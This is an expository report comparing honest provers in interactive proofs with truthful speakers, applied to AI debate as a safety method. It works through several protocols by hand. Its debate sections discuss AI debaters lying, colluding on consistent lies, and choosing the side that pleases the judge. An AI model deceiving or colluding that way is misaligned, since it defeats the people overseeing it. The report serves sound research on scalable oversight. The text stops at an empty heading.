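# The honest prover and the truthful speaker in interactive proofs and AI debate

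## What is an honest prover, and what is a truthful speaker?

In an interactive proof, a strong but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weak one, the verifier, that a claim is true. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. Computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s and use them in cryptography and in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In 2018, three researchers at the AI company OpenAI borrowed the idea for a safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who could not have worked out the answer alone.

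People in these fields don't all mean the same thing by "honest." An honest prover plays the strategy the protocol prescribes. In ordinary speech, an honest person asserts only what he or she believes. In this report, "truthful speaker" means an agent that asserts only what it believes. Unlike a truthful speaker, an honest prover doesn't need beliefs, because a program is enough to play the prescribed strategy.

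### Proofs with a conversation in them

Someone can prove that a map can be coloured with three colours, so that no two neighbours match, by writing down such a colouring. Finding it may take enormous effort, but anyone can check it quickly. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, such as this colouring, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

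Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, loosened this picture. They let the verifier toss coins and ask questions, and they put up with a tiny chance of error. Their definition starts from a set L of true claims. An interactive proof system for L is a pair of machines, a prover A with unlimited computing power and a verifier B restricted to polynomial time, that meets two conditions. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, call them completeness and soundness:

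- Completeness: if the claim x is in L, then B, talking to A, accepts with probability at least 1 − |x|^−k, for every constant k once x is long enough (|x| is the length of x).
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then B accepts with probability at most |x|^−k, whatever machine A′ has taken the prover's place.

The exact error rates matter little, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and go by majority vote. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the same definition with an explicit error rate for each condition, and requires only that the two rates add up to less than 1.

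Completeness is a guarantee about A, the particular machine that the protocol's designer specified in advance, while soundness covers every possible machine A′. To distinguish A from other provers, writers usually call it the "honest prover" and call provers that do something else "cheating" or "dishonest". The early papers use plainer words. Goldwasser and colleagues describe parties that "follow the protocol" or "cheat", and Goldreich and colleagues write of a "prescribed" or "predetermined" prover.

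None of this requires the verifier to trust anyone. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, B does not even need to know what program it is interacting with, as long as it can rely on its own coin flips. If the protocol is sound, the prover's motives can't hurt the verifier. That is the appeal of interactive proofs, and it explains why nobody described the prover's character.

László Babai independently arrived at a variant of interactive proofs. In the exposition by Babai and Moran (1988), King Arthur recognises the supernatural intellect of the wizard Merlin but does not trust him. Arthur's moves are coin tosses, which Merlin can see. Merlin replies with the best moves available, always trying to persuade Arthur that x belongs to L. At the end a referee, a simple machine whose rules both players know, declares the winner. The definition requires that Merlin's chance of winning under best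 play be well above one half when x belongs to L and well below one half when it doesn't. Merlin plays to win whether the claim is true or false, so the definition doesn't need separate honest and dishonest Merlins. Arthur is safe because Merlin usually loses on false claims even when he plays perfectly.

### Two graphs and a coin

The standard example comes from Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second just by renumbering the points. The prover claims that two given graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic, and each round of the protocol goes like this:

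1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick G0 or G1, shuffles the numbering of its points at random, and sends the shuffled graph H to the prover.
2. The prover sends back one bit, 0 or 1, to indicate which graph H came from.
3. The verifier compares the bit with the coin and rejects if they differ.

Suppose each graph has four points and three lines. In G0 the lines join the points in a row, and in G1 all three lines meet at one point. However the verifier shuffles the numbers, the prover can look for a point in H where three lines meet. H came from G1 if it has such a point and from G0 otherwise. The prover is right every time, so the verifier always accepts. The same holds for any two graphs that differ in more than their numbering, since H is then a copy of exactly one of them and a prover with unlimited computing power can find out which.

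Now suppose the claim is false, and G1 is also a row of four points, numbered in a different order. There are twelve distinct ways to number a row of four (reading it backwards gives nothing new), and H is equally likely to be any of the twelve whichever way the coin fell. H therefore carries no information about the coin. Whatever the prover does, its bit matches with probability exactly 1/2, and over k rounds it survives with probability 2^−k. Ten rounds leave a cheat about one chance in a thousand, and thirty leave less than one in a billion. (Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the copies in one batch, and the arithmetic comes out the same.)

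Anyone can check without help whether two graphs with four points are isomorphic. But nobody has shown that graph non-isomorphism is in NP, so for large graphs there may be no short certificate that a prover could write down. A prover can still convince a verifier that two large graphs are not isomorphic through a conversation that uses coin tosses.

When the two graphs are isomorphic, the honest prover must still answer with the graph that H is a copy of, but H is now a copy of both, so any bits comply. The prover also cannot say "the claim is false", because the protocol contains no such message. This is deliberate, as Goldwasser and colleagues write that when x lies outside L, A "is not required to convince B of the contrary". Completeness puts no condition on A in that case, and soundness treats A like any other A′, so the definition of an honest prover covers only the cases where the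 claim it argues for is true. Goldreich and colleagues add that an interactive proof for a set of claims does not guarantee one for their negations.

The definition of an honest prover doesn't involve belief either. A giant table that lists the right bit for every possible H has no beliefs, but it could replace the prover in the graph game and still satisfy completeness.

In cryptography, any party to a protocol, including the verifier, is "honest" if it runs the program the protocol assigns it. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which a verifier can cheat without lying. Their protocol resembles the graph game but uses numbers. The verifier builds numbers from coin tosses and sends them to the prover, which replies whether each one is a quadratic residue modulo x, that is, whether some perfect square leaves that number as its remainder on division by x. A verifier could cheat by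 sending 42 as its first number and then behaving properly. From the reply it would learn whether 42 is a quadratic residue modulo x, which it may have no quick way of finding out alone. It has cheated because its program called for a number built from coin tosses, though it has told no lie, since 42 isn't a statement.

### Assertion, belief and lying

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the shop is open", so neither a question nor a bare number is an assertion. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes the proposition. Lying is, roughly, insincere assertion. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), citing Mahon, gives the usual definition of a human lie as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Philosophers disagree about borderline cases, such as whether someone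 who means to deceive but accidentally says something true has lied.

Evans and colleagues wanted standards for AI systems that talk, and for that they had to separate three properties that people tend to run together. Let S stand for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

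A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. For example, a system that mistakes a bird in the sky for a plane is honest but wrong if it says "plane". If it says "bird", it is right but dishonest, because it doesn't believe what it is saying.

This report calls a speaker truthful if it asserts only what it believes, and calls a statement correct if it matches the facts. Evans and colleagues use "honest" for a speaker that asserts only what it believes and "truthful" for saying what is true, but here "honest" already describes provers. The system that says "plane" in good faith is therefore a truthful speaker making an incorrect statement.

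Evans and colleagues think a standard requiring AI systems to assert only what they believe would be worth having, but not enough. One problem is working out what a system believes. They suggest that a good way of ascribing beliefs should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations that produce its behaviour. This is hard to do for a large neural network, and a developer who wanted a system that could get away with lying might deliberately make it hard to interpret. It can also be unclear who the speaker is. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and a group of connected AI systems could do the same without any one of them asserting something it disbelieves.

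They also describe "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for saying something false and also for saying only what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. For these reasons they define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition still captures the harm of lying and is a sensible choice for a regulator, but it gives up the ordinary concept of a lie.

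Unlike an honest prover, a truthful speaker must have beliefs and send messages that express propositions matching those beliefs. One can read the bit 1 in the graph game as the sentence "H is a copy of G1", which is correct when the graphs differ. But the proof that the protocol works depends only on how often one bit equals another.

Silence shows the difference from the other side. Evans and colleagues notice that a system with no beliefs that never states anything satisfies all three of their conditions trivially, so they want developers to aim for a system that also has something to say. A prover that never says anything fails completeness at once. An honest prover has a job to do, namely to get true claims accepted, whereas a truthful speaker is only under a restriction. Nor does that restriction lapse when the claim under discussion is false, which is exactly where the definition of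 an honest prover runs out. (It doesn't stop anyone from misleading people with sincere and correct statements. Evans and colleagues leave that to a broader ideal, which they consider too vague to enforce.)

### Two debaters and a judge

Debate is a setting in which both meanings of "honest" are available. The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They were worried about AI systems whose answers are too complicated for people to check, and their remedy was to have a second system look for the flaws. The simplest version has five parts:

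1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debate is a training method, so once the agents have learned to play well, a user can take the answer from the second step and skip the argument. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

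They support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge that checks a single agent's answer can solve the problems in NP, while one that watches two perfect debaters for a polynomial number of turns can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Interactive proofs with a single prover can solve exactly the same class, and Hammond and Adam-Day list debate alongside them as a proof protocol with two provers and one verifier.

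Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which can be shown on a small scale. Alice says that there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total between the two halves, so she says there are 4 from 1 to 8, which is right, and 3 from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits again, with 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the last four numbers. She now says there is 1 prime in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16, Alice has to say which of the two is prime and chooses 15, and the judge observes that 15 is 3 times 5. Narrowing 2^n numbers to one takes n halvings, or four in this case, so the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

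Irving and colleagues say that Alice is "lying" about a range in this game when her count for it is wrong. It doesn't matter whether she knows this. If she had miscounted in good faith, Bob would have caught her in the same four moves. "Lie" here means an incorrect claim, and the honest strategy is the one that gives correct counts.

Their experiment uses "honest" in yet another way, for the player assigned the true label. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, can't see. Each player argues for a label, and they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The other player, the liar, can pick any false label. With six pixels revealed at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar committed in advance to one false label, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels,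 the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

That is decent evidence that the true label is easier to defend in this game, but it has no bearing on whether either player meant what it said. The honest player was honest only in the sense that it had the right label to defend. Neither player could misreport a pixel, and both used the same search to find pixels that would sway the judge.

When the debaters are people, "honest" has its ordinary meaning again. Irving and colleagues advise experimenters to assign sides at random, because two human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth "purely out of inclination". *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that OpenAI ran on physics puzzles in late 2019. In one set-up, a debater "defends the correct answer and is honest throughout". These are two separate conditions, since a debater can defend the correct answer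 with arguments they know to be bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is also concerned with how debaters behave. Its experimenters dropped the original proposal's rule that judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

Theorists have mostly kept the older usage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgement as a black box and apply "honest" and "dishonest" to strategies. They prove that the honest strategy can succeed with a polynomial number of simulation steps, even when the dishonest one may use exponentially many.

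Irving and colleagues hoped for something closer to a truthful speaker. At equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its play alone, they expected both agents to "try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible". They considered a rule that would reward both agents whenever both are honest, but decided against it. "We have no a priori definition of honesty," they explain, so two agents rewarded for honesty could collude on a pair of lies that sound consistent. Their final rules reward only winning. Whether the winning strategy is also honest then depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say is an empirical matter in any particular setting.

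## When does following the protocol differ from speaking truthfully?

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie may be an empirical question for debates in English, but for at least one interactive proof it can be settled mathematically. In the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, a prover claims to know the total of a sum that is far too long for the verifier to add up. A prover with the right total can convince the verifier every time. A prover with the wrong total has to follow its first false message with more false ones until the verifier catches it or it gets lucky, and one can calculate how likely it is to get lucky.

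### Checking a sum

Take g(x1, x2) = x1x2 + x1, and do all the arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13 (so 5 × 3 = 2). Setting x1 and x2 to 0 or 1 in all four ways gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 3. Nobody needs a prover to add four numbers, but a sum over 100 such variables has 2^100 terms, and sum-check deals with it in 100 rounds. With two variables, the steps in Kalai's *The Sum-Check Protocol* (2025), a set of lecture notes from MIT, come to this:

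1. The prover leaves x1 open, adds up over x2, and sends the result as a formula in X. The right formula is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X = 3X.
2. The verifier checks that the formula is a straight line, because neither variable appears in g to a higher power than one. It also checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and 0 + 3 = 3.
3. The verifier picks one of the 13 numbers at random, calls it r1, and sends it to the prover. What remains to prove is that the terms with x1 = r1 add up to 3r1.
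4. The prover sends the line g(r1, X) = r1X + r1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are r1 and 2r1, add up to 3r1.
5. The verifier picks a second random number r2, works out g(r1, r2) for itself, and accepts if the line from step 4 has that value at r2.

We can read each of these messages as a claim. A prover that sends 3X claims that leaving x1 open and summing over the other variables gives 3X. Only one line makes such a claim true, and the protocol tells the prover to send that line. So a prover that can do the sums and wants to say only true things will send the same messages as an honest prover, and the two notions of honesty agree.

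Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. It can't send 3X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, but it can pass the check by sending 4X. Kalai's proof relies on the fact that when the current claim is false, any message that passes the verifier's check must also be false. But 4X and 3X agree at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick r1 = 0, which has a 1 in 13 chance, the prover only has to show that the terms with x1 = 0 add up to 4 × 0 = 0, which is true. It can then truthfully send the prescribed second line, which is 0 everywhere, and the verifier will accept the false total of 4.

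If r1 is anything else, the prover has to defend 4r1 as the total of terms that add up to 3r1, so it needs a second false line. The line 2r1X + r1 passes the check, because r1 + 3r1 = 4r1, and it agrees with the true line r1X + r1 only at X = 0. That gives the prover another chance of 1 in 13. Its total chance of success is

1/13 + (12/13 × 1/13) = 25/169, or about 15%.

No prover can do better with a false total, because two different lines agree at one point at most. The same reasoning gives a general bound for m variables, none raised to a power higher than d, when the arithmetic uses |F| numbers. A false polynomial of degree at most d agrees with the true one at no more than d points, so the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most d/|F| in any one round and at most md/|F| over all the rounds. In the example the bound is 2/13, or 26/169, which is slightly above the exact figure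 because adding the two chances counts their overlap twice. The modulus 13 is only for illustration, and with 100 variables that appear only to the first power and a prime close to 2^61, the bound is below one in 10^16.

### Four provers

A prover can follow the protocol or not, and it can be sincere or not. All four combinations can occur with this one sum.

In the simplest case, the prover works out 3X, believes it and sends it. But a clerk who operates the prover's program could follow the protocol without being sincere. He might be convinced that the program has a bug and that the total is really 4, yet pass on every line it prints and vouch for each one. He would be asserting things he doesn't believe, but the verifier would still accept because the messages are the ones the protocol prescribes.

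Next, a prover claims the correct total of 3 but makes an honest mistake in the first step, sending X + 1 instead of 3X. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the line passes the check. It agrees with 3X only at X = 7. For any other r1, the verifier expects the second line's values to add up to r1 + 1. The prover makes no further mistakes and sends a line whose values add up to 3r1, so the verifier rejects. The fourth prover is the cheat that knows the total is 3 and claims 4.

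| Prover | Follows the protocol | Sincere | Chance that the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 3X and believes it | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Clerk who sends 3X but believes the total is 4 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Claims 3, slips and sends X + 1 in good faith | No | Yes | 1/13, about 8% |
| Knows the total is 3 and claims 4 | No | No | 25/169, about 15% |

A sincere prover that makes a mistake does worse than a cheating prover, even though the sincere prover's total is correct. The cheating prover knows it has to keep its answers consistent, whereas the sincere prover is unaware of its mistake and so doesn't adjust its later answers to fit it.

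The general definition of soundness doesn't cover that slip, because it applies only to false claims. Sum-check has a stronger guarantee. According to lecture slides from Georgetown University, if the prover does not send the prescribed messages, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ℓd/|F|, where ℓ is the number of variables. This holds even when the claimed total is correct, so the verifier will probably reject a bad proof of a true claim, whether the prover made a mistake or cheated.

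A program has no place in the table, because it is neither sincere nor insincere. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) defines a prover as just a function, which takes the current problem, the verifier's random value and some stored data, and returns a reply and new data to store. The definition had to be complete because published proof systems often contain errors, so the security proof was written for Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The verifier always accepts a true claim when the prover is the prescribed function, and the bound on the probability that it accepts a false claim holds for any function.

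(Their bound is n·deg(p)/|F|, where n is the number of variables and deg(p) is the total degree of the polynomial. For x1x2 + x1 the total degree is 2, so the bound is 4/13. They mention that counting the degree in each variable separately gives a tighter one.)

Those definitions contain no term for belief. If the proof had relied on the prover believing its messages, it would not have passed Isabelle's checks. Some proof systems do test whether a prover "knows" something, but this technical sense of knowing doesn't require belief either.

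### Sincere, right and rejected

A truthful speaker can also fail as a prover without making any mistake. Suppose it tells the verifier, "The total is 3, and I have checked it twice." The statement is sincere and correct, but the verifier must reject it because the speaker sent no line to check. Further truths, such as that every term with x1 = 0 is 0, won't help unless the verifier's procedure calls for them.

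The same thing happens in debate. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the debate goes on, and Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. But if she replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This holds even if Hawaii really is the best choice and Alice has just realised it, since an agent that switches arguments admits defeat.

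Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. They adopt it because a debate can only be short if it follows a single line of argument. They are also interested in agents at the end of training, which would have opened with Hawaii. The rule does not harm those agents, but it penalises a truthful speaker that is still learning.

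"I don't know" gets similar treatment. From a truthful speaker it is a report about the speaker, and usually nobody argues with it. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance only if it also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise an agent could plead ignorance about everything. In one of their examples, Alice says that a certain board game will go on too long for a debate of 100 moves to settle who wins. The two then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. Her admission was a claim about the game, and she had to defend it like any other. (Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, make such admissions much harder to judge.)

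### Moves that assert nothing

Sum-check needs no opponent because its use of polynomials makes the verifier likely to keep following a false claim. Kalai describes a cruder protocol in which the prover splits its total into two parts, one for x1 = 0 and one for x1 = 1, and the verifier picks one at random to examine further. If only one part is false, the verifier has an even chance of picking the true one, and after m rounds the chance that it has followed the falsehood throughout can be as low as 2^−m. The prime-counting debate in the previous section also works by halving, but there Bob knows which half is wrong and points to it.

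With polynomials, a single random point tests both halves at once. The verifier then needs the value of g at points such as x1 = 7, which never occur in the original sum. A formula can be evaluated there, but a person who can judge what follows if x1 is 0 or 1 has no basis for judging what follows if it is 7. Debate is meant for human judges, so it goes back to using an opponent instead of a random point.

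Irving and colleagues' result about PSPACE uses an opponent in a game where nobody has to say anything. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and consider this formula:

∃x ∀y (x ≥ y)

Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1. The formula ∃x ∀y (x ≥ y) means that some x is at least as large as every y. Alice wants the formula to be true and Bob wants it to be false. Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, and the judge checks whether x ≥ y. If Alice picks 1, she wins whatever Bob picks. If the formula is instead ∃x ∀y (x = y), which means that some x equals every y, Bob wins by picking whichever number Alice didn't. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true, so a judge who can only compare two digits learns whether the whole formula holds.

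Debates with more moves can settle harder problems. The judge H is a polynomial-time algorithm that is given a question q. With no moves, the judge can settle only problems in P. One move by Alice gives ∃x H(q, x), which is NP, and a reply by Bob gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Each extra move adds a level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The proof is short, because a textbook theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is an H such that the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2 … H(q, x0, x1, x2, …) holds. Irving and colleagues add that this formula describes a debate. If each of 100 moves is a single bit, there are 2^100 ways the debate could go. The judge sees only one of them, and it is reliable evidence only if the loser could not have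 won by playing better.

Logicians studied such games long before anyone connected them with AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes how Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka used them to explain what it means for a sentence to be true. One player names an object at each "for every x", the other names one at each "there is an x", and play continues with the rest of the sentence. The sentence is true if the "there is" player has a winning strategy. Hintikka suggested that this player should think of the other as a hostile Nature. According to the entry, this story is unconvincing, partly because Nature's motives make no difference to the game. Players' motives make no difference to any board game either. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that one can treat any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it. Go is such a game,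 and its players don't assert anything when they place a stone.

When Alice picks x = 1, she claims something only if we assign a meaning to her move. The natural meaning is that the rest of the formula, with her number filled in, is true. In the first game, her move means "1 is at least as large as every y", which is correct. Bob's reply has to mean that the rest of the formula is false. If he picks 0, he is claiming that 1 ≥ 0 is false, and if he picks 1, he is claiming that 1 ≥ 1 is false. Both claims are wrong, so he can avoid saying something untrue only by conceding.

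In the second game, Alice has no true claim to make, since neither 0 nor 1 equals every y. The same pattern holds for formulas of any length. If "there is an x such that…" is false, then what follows is false for every x, so Alice makes a false claim whichever x she picks. Bob is in the same position whenever "for every y…" is true. A player on the true side always has at least one true claim to make.

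Bob's move could also mean just "I pick 0" or "0 is my best try", and then he could play to the end without saying anything untrue. The theorem holds under every reading, so we can't use it to decide whether the loser has lied.

### The debater assigned the false side

Medieval logicians held debates called obligationes, in which the disputants agreed on a starting statement, typically a false one, and the respondent had to answer questions as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives the example "Plato is running". The respondent must grant whatever follows from this statement and deny whatever is incompatible with it, so he has to deny that Plato is sitting, even if he can see Plato in a chair. He follows the rules by saying something he doesn't believe, but he isn't lying, because both disputants know that his answers are for the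 sake of the exercise.

AI debate lacks that shared understanding. The judge doesn't know which side is false, and each debater presents its answer as the right one, which is much closer to assertion. Irving and colleagues stress that their design doesn't force either agent to lie, because both choose what to argue for. But their experiments, and most that followed, assign sides, as does the quantified-formula game, where Alice always argues that the formula is true.

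Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that debate experiments have equated arguing for the wrong answer with lying. A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and one assigned the right answer may not. Carro and colleagues worry that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one, which would undermine the premise of debate.

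That worry is justified where a judge responds to persuasiveness, but it doesn't apply to the formal games, where the judge checks a number or a formula rather than the debater's conviction.

To find out what their debaters believed, Carro and colleagues gave four language models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times, took the most frequent answer as the model's view, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after the rewording. Consistency is a reasonable first test of belief, although a lookup table would also pass it. They then described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Because these questions had no agreed correct answer, the result doesn't show whether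 a model would defend a plain falsehood. It suggests that a debater free to choose its side won't necessarily choose the one it believes.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, attributes the problem to the scoring. It argues that because ordinary debate is zero-sum, "there is always supposed to be a dishonest player", with one agent giving the best answer and the other looking for a plausible lie. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they couldn't safely use it to punish lies during training, because one of the two agents might then have no way to play, and training might stall.

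The essay proposes a different scoring rule, in which the judge assesses each turn as it comes. If a turn seems to defeat the previous one, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, while conceding earns nothing. Suppose an agent has a lie that will convince the judge until the opponent exposes it. If the debate continues, the agent gains 1 point and then loses 2, so conceding would have been better. If the penalty were only 1 point, the agent would break even when exposed and gain a point whenever the debate ended before the opponent could reply.

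Under these rules, an agent that has run out of true things to say does best to stop, as long as the debate is likely enough to continue and lies are reliably exposed. The second condition matters more, because if an agent can always find another convincing lie, honest play is only one of several stable outcomes, and the judge can't tell which one has occurred. After a discussion with a commenter, the author conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to zero-sum scoring.

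### When the two notions coincide

In sum-check, an honest prover and a truthful speaker send the same messages if a few assumptions hold. We have to read each message as a claim, and the prescribed message must be the only one whose claim is true. The speaker must be competent, meaning it can work out in time which message that is, and its beliefs about this must be true. It must also send something, since silence never violates truthfulness. The speaker then sends a message it believes, and because its beliefs are true, that message is the prescribed one. Conversely, an honest prover that holds those beliefs is sincere.

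A truthful prover can fail to follow the protocol because it lacks competence or true beliefs, like the one that sent X + 1, or because it has no duty to speak, like the one that announced the right total and stopped. A prover that lacks true beliefs can also follow the protocol without speaking truthfully, like the clerk, who sent the right lines without believing them.

Whether only one message is true depends on the protocol. In the quantified-formula game, the player on the true side may have several winning moves. A truthful speaker might choose a different one from the one the protocol prescribes, but it still wins. Having more than one true answer is a bigger problem in the graph game from the previous section. When the two graphs are isomorphic, either bit is a true answer, so a prover that makes one false opening claim can be truthful in every round after it and still have a chance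 of winning.

If we read a player's moves as claims, the player on the false side of a quantified formula has no true message to send. Therefore, when a debate assigns the two debaters opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at most one of them can both follow the protocol and speak truthfully.

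## Can a proof system test what the prover knows or believes?

As the clerk example showed, sum-check can't reveal what a prover thinks of its own messages. Some other protocols can show that a prover has a particular piece of secret information. Others pay the prover so that it expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes.

### Extracting a secret

A computer can use a proof system to test what a user knows when she logs in. In an example from *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992), Alice registers by multiplying two large primes to get N, squaring a number Y of her choice, and giving the computer N and X, the remainder when Y² is divided by N. Later she logs in by proving that she knows a square root of X modulo N. Everyone already agrees that X has a square root, so a proof that one exists would be useless, and the computer has to check that the person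 logging in knows one. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir) likewise has people prove who they are by demonstrating knowledge instead of proving assertions.

A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr does the same job and is easy to work by hand. Multiply modulo 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, and we can do arithmetic on exponents modulo 11. Alice's secret is 7, and she publishes 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. Anyone can recover the 7 from numbers this small by trial, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer with suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long. To log in:

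1. Alice picks a random exponent, say 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 4.
3. Alice multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random exponent. This gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, so she sends 9.
4. The verifier checks that 2^9 equals 8 × 13^4. Both leave 6, so it accepts.

If the challenge had been 6, Alice would have answered 1, because 6 × 7 + 3 = 45. Someone who had both answers to the same first message could subtract one from the other, which removes the random 3, and solve for the secret:

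(9 − 1)/(4 − 6) = 8/(−2) = −4 = 7 modulo 11

A real verifier never gets both answers, because Alice picks a new random exponent each time. But Bellare and Goldreich's definition uses a hypothetical algorithm, the knowledge extractor, which can give the prover any partial conversation and read its next message. It can send 4, read 9, rewind to just after the 8, and send 6. A prover "knows" the secret if an efficient extractor can compute it with this access.

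A single accepted conversation would not be enough to show that the prover knows the secret. Suppose Bob doesn't know that the secret is 7 but guesses that the challenge will be 4. He picks the answer 9 in advance and computes the first message that would make the check succeed, 2^9/13^4 = 8. If the verifier does send 4, Bob passes with the same three numbers as Alice. If it sends anything else, he can't work out a correct answer, because a second correct answer would let him compute the secret. His chance of passing is 1 in 11.

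For the general definition, let R be a relation that pairs each public input x with the secrets that fit it, called witnesses. Let p(x) be the probability that a given prover gets accepted. The knowledge error κ(x) is, roughly, the chance that the verifier accepts a prover that doesn't know a witness, which is 1/11 in the example. Bellare and Goldreich set two conditions:

- Non-triviality: there is a prover that the verifier always accepts whenever x has a witness.
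- Validity: there is one extractor that works on every prover with p(x) > κ(x). It outputs a witness after an expected number of steps of at most |x|^c/(p(x) − κ(x)), where c is a constant.

The extractor may take longer with a prover that rarely succeeds, but it must eventually succeed. Most earlier definitions required nothing when the prover's chance of success was too small. Bellare and Goldreich illustrate why that matters with a service that decrypts a message only for someone who proves they already know its contents. If the proof guarantees nothing about provers that succeed only occasionally, nobody can show that the service reveals nothing new. Repeating the protocol m times in sequence reduces the knowledge error to about κ^m, so ten logins in a row would leave Bob about one chance in 26 billion.

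Neither condition applies when x has no witness. Soundness is a separate property, which a designer can add if the application needs it. Alice's application doesn't need it, since nobody doubts that the root exists.

Proofs of knowledge can also stop the cheating verifier that sent 42 to learn something it couldn't work out alone. In the graph game, the verifier can first prove to the prover that it knows how to renumber one of the two original graphs to get H. A verifier that knows this already knows which graph H came from, so it learns nothing new from the prover's bit. This is part of what makes the proof "zero-knowledge", meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

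Knowledge here is an ability. *A precise computational approach to knowledge* (Pass, 2006) describes Goldwasser and colleagues' notion as one that bounds a player's knowledge by its potential computing power. This ability and belief can each exist without the other. Someone who sincerely believes that the secret is 5 answers correctly only when the challenge is 0, so she passes 1 time in 11, the same as Bob. Someone who remembers 7 but is convinced that she has remembered it wrongly passes every time if she uses it anyway. A program with 7 in its memory also passes, even if it prints "I have no idea" whenever anyone asks it for the secret.

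An extractor for beliefs would need a different kind of definition. The relation R is fixed before anyone knows who the prover will be, and 7 fits 13 whoever is logging in. Whether a prover believes a claim is a fact about that prover, so it can't be a witness in this sense. Bellare and Goldreich also deliberately keep the prover's private inputs and coin tosses from the extractor, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates. (Researchers who hope to get at what a neural network knows but doesn't say call their problem eliciting latent knowledge.)

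Bob can't reliably pass the test, but Alice can fail it on purpose by sending wrong answers, so a failure doesn't show that the prover lacks the secret.

### What a player can rule out

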